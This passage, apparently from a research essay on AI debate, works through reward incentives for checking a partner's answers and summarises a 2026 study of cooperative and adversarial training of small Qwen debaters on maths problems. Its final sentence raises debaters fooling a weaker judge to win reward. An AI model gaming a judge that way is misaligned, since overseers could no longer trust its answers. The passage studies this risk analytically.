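For a partner who is right 86% of the time, λ has to exceed about 10.3, so the penalty for a wrong acceptance must be more than 11 times the reward for a correct one. The required penalty grows as the partner improves, so checking becomes harder to motivate as mistakes become rarer. Rewarding evidence, and not only the outcome, avoids this problem if a program can verify the evidence.

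Some adversarial pressure may therefore be useful even in cooperative training. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained pairs of small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, to perform well together in three-round debates on grade-school mathematics problems. Each debater first answered alone. One method trained ordinary partners together, and the other added an adversarial partner to make the debaters less dependent on whom they worked with. The adversarial partner left the accuracy of initial answers about the same and slightly lowered post-debate accuracy during training. That loss seems acceptable if the debaters become harder to mislead. But the experiment used problems with known answers and no weaker judge, so it doesn't show how cooperative debaters would behave if their reward depended on a judge they could fool.
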